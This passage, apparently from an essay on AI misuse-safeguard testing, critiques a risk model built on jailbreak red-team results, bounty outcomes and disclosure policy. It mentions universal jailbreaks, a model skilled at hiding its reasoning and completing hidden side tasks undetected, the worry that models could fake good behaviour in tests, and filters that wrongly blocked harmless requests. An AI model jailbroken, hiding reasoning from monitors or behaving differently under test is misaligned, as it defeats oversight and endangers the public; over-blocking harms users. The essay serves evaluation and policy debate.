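The calculation also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, but jailbreaks spread. In Anthropic's public demonstration, 335 of the 339 participants never got past all eight questions, so a model of the typical participant would have made the defence look strong. One of the other four had a universal jailbreak that anybody could have used if it had leaked. To address this, Clymer and colleagues let testers use shared jailbreaks, so that a leak would soon appear in the estimate. They also simulate a collapse of all the safeguards, which leaves the developer three months to act. But the simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak wouldn't lead more people to try, or to try sooner. If it did, the developer would have less time.

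Another assumption is that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply spend longer. This can make safeguards look too effective. Suppose evasion slowed everything in the example eightfold, so that four months of work achieved what half a month would have. The formula would then put the chance of success at zero, below the 1% for someone with no assistant, and the developer would conclude that releasing its assistant reduces harm. In reality, a frustrated user would carry on without the assistant. The calculation is conservative only if the chance of success never falls below the figure for people working alone.

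Time is also the only way the assistant affects risk in this model. An assistant might increase the number of attempts by making people more confident, or increase the damage from each success by improving their plans. A developer could raise *a* and *D* to allow for this, but the red-team results wouldn't help it decide by how much.

The argument's first claim is that the assistant can increase risk above the threshold only by helping novices in one particular way. Of the argument's assumptions, this may be the one that has held up least well over time. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers have more than $30,000, more skill than a novice and perhaps more patience than any red team. A developer of a model like this would need a separate estimate for them, and testers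 who could plausibly match them would be expensive and rare.

The example also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. One reason given in 2025 was that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its visible reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in tests of misuse safeguards, and a model would need an odd motive to help novices cause harm. But a developer could no longer reuse the 2025 reason without new evidence.

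Clymer and colleagues defend the exercise by arguing that an uncertain model is generally better than none, as long as readers treat it with caution when the answer depends on its details. This is persuasive for comparing options. In the example, the safeguards remove about 77% of the harm that the assistant adds, whatever the values of *a* and *D*. The argument is less persuasive when a company wants to show that the harm is below a specific threshold, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't show this when the threshold is only 40% away. NIST's old password rule had the same weakness when it turned a rough score into an exact number of permitted guesses.

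Harm also depends on more than safeguards. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the example, describes it as one path among several and mentions making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattack. In the formula, greater resilience lowers the damage from a successful attempt or the chance of success, but doesn't change the evasion time.

### Should the results be public?

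The main reason to publish safeguard tests is so that outsiders can check them. Cunningham and colleagues published the number of attempts and breaks for each version, so anyone can calculate that the last improvement could be due to chance. They also reported that experts succeeded where bounty participants had failed, so readers know how far to trust a bounty in which no one succeeds. The public could make neither judgment if a company published only "no universal jailbreak found."

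Governments have another reason to publish test findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government wants to build trust and give policymakers and companies shared evidence. It also says the AI Security Institute's findings help companies take risk into account when they release models. If the Institute reported faults only to the companies, buyers and foreign regulators wouldn't learn of them.

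Publishing test results is risky because attackers read them too. This can matter a lot, since the ten-minute break the Institute reported used an attack that was already public. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak scores 0 for how easily others can find it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is published, so publication alone can raise its severity.

Anthropic also cites the long-standing view in computer security that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. A developer can block a specific jailbreak, just as a program's owner can usually fix a specific flaw, but the idea behind the jailbreak may work again with small changes, on the same model or another company's. The developer of an open-weight model also can't withdraw the copies people already have.

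Most publishers release the outcome and withhold the method. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their filters for security, and the Institute doesn't disclose its most dangerous test tasks. This protects against copying, and readers can still judge a success rate or a number of hours without seeing the prompts. Withholding the names of the models has greater drawbacks. Customers can't use the Institute's comparison to avoid the company whose safeguards testers broke in 30 minutes, and that company is under little pressure to improve. The AI Security Leaderboard names models and withholds only the attacks.

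Even careful test results soon go out of date. The June bounty for Fable 5 tested filters that Anthropic had changed by the beginning of July, and the change affected harmless requests as well as harmful ones. By September 1, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, whose filters had a wider margin of caution and mistakenly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. The new model was also allowed to look for flaws in source code.
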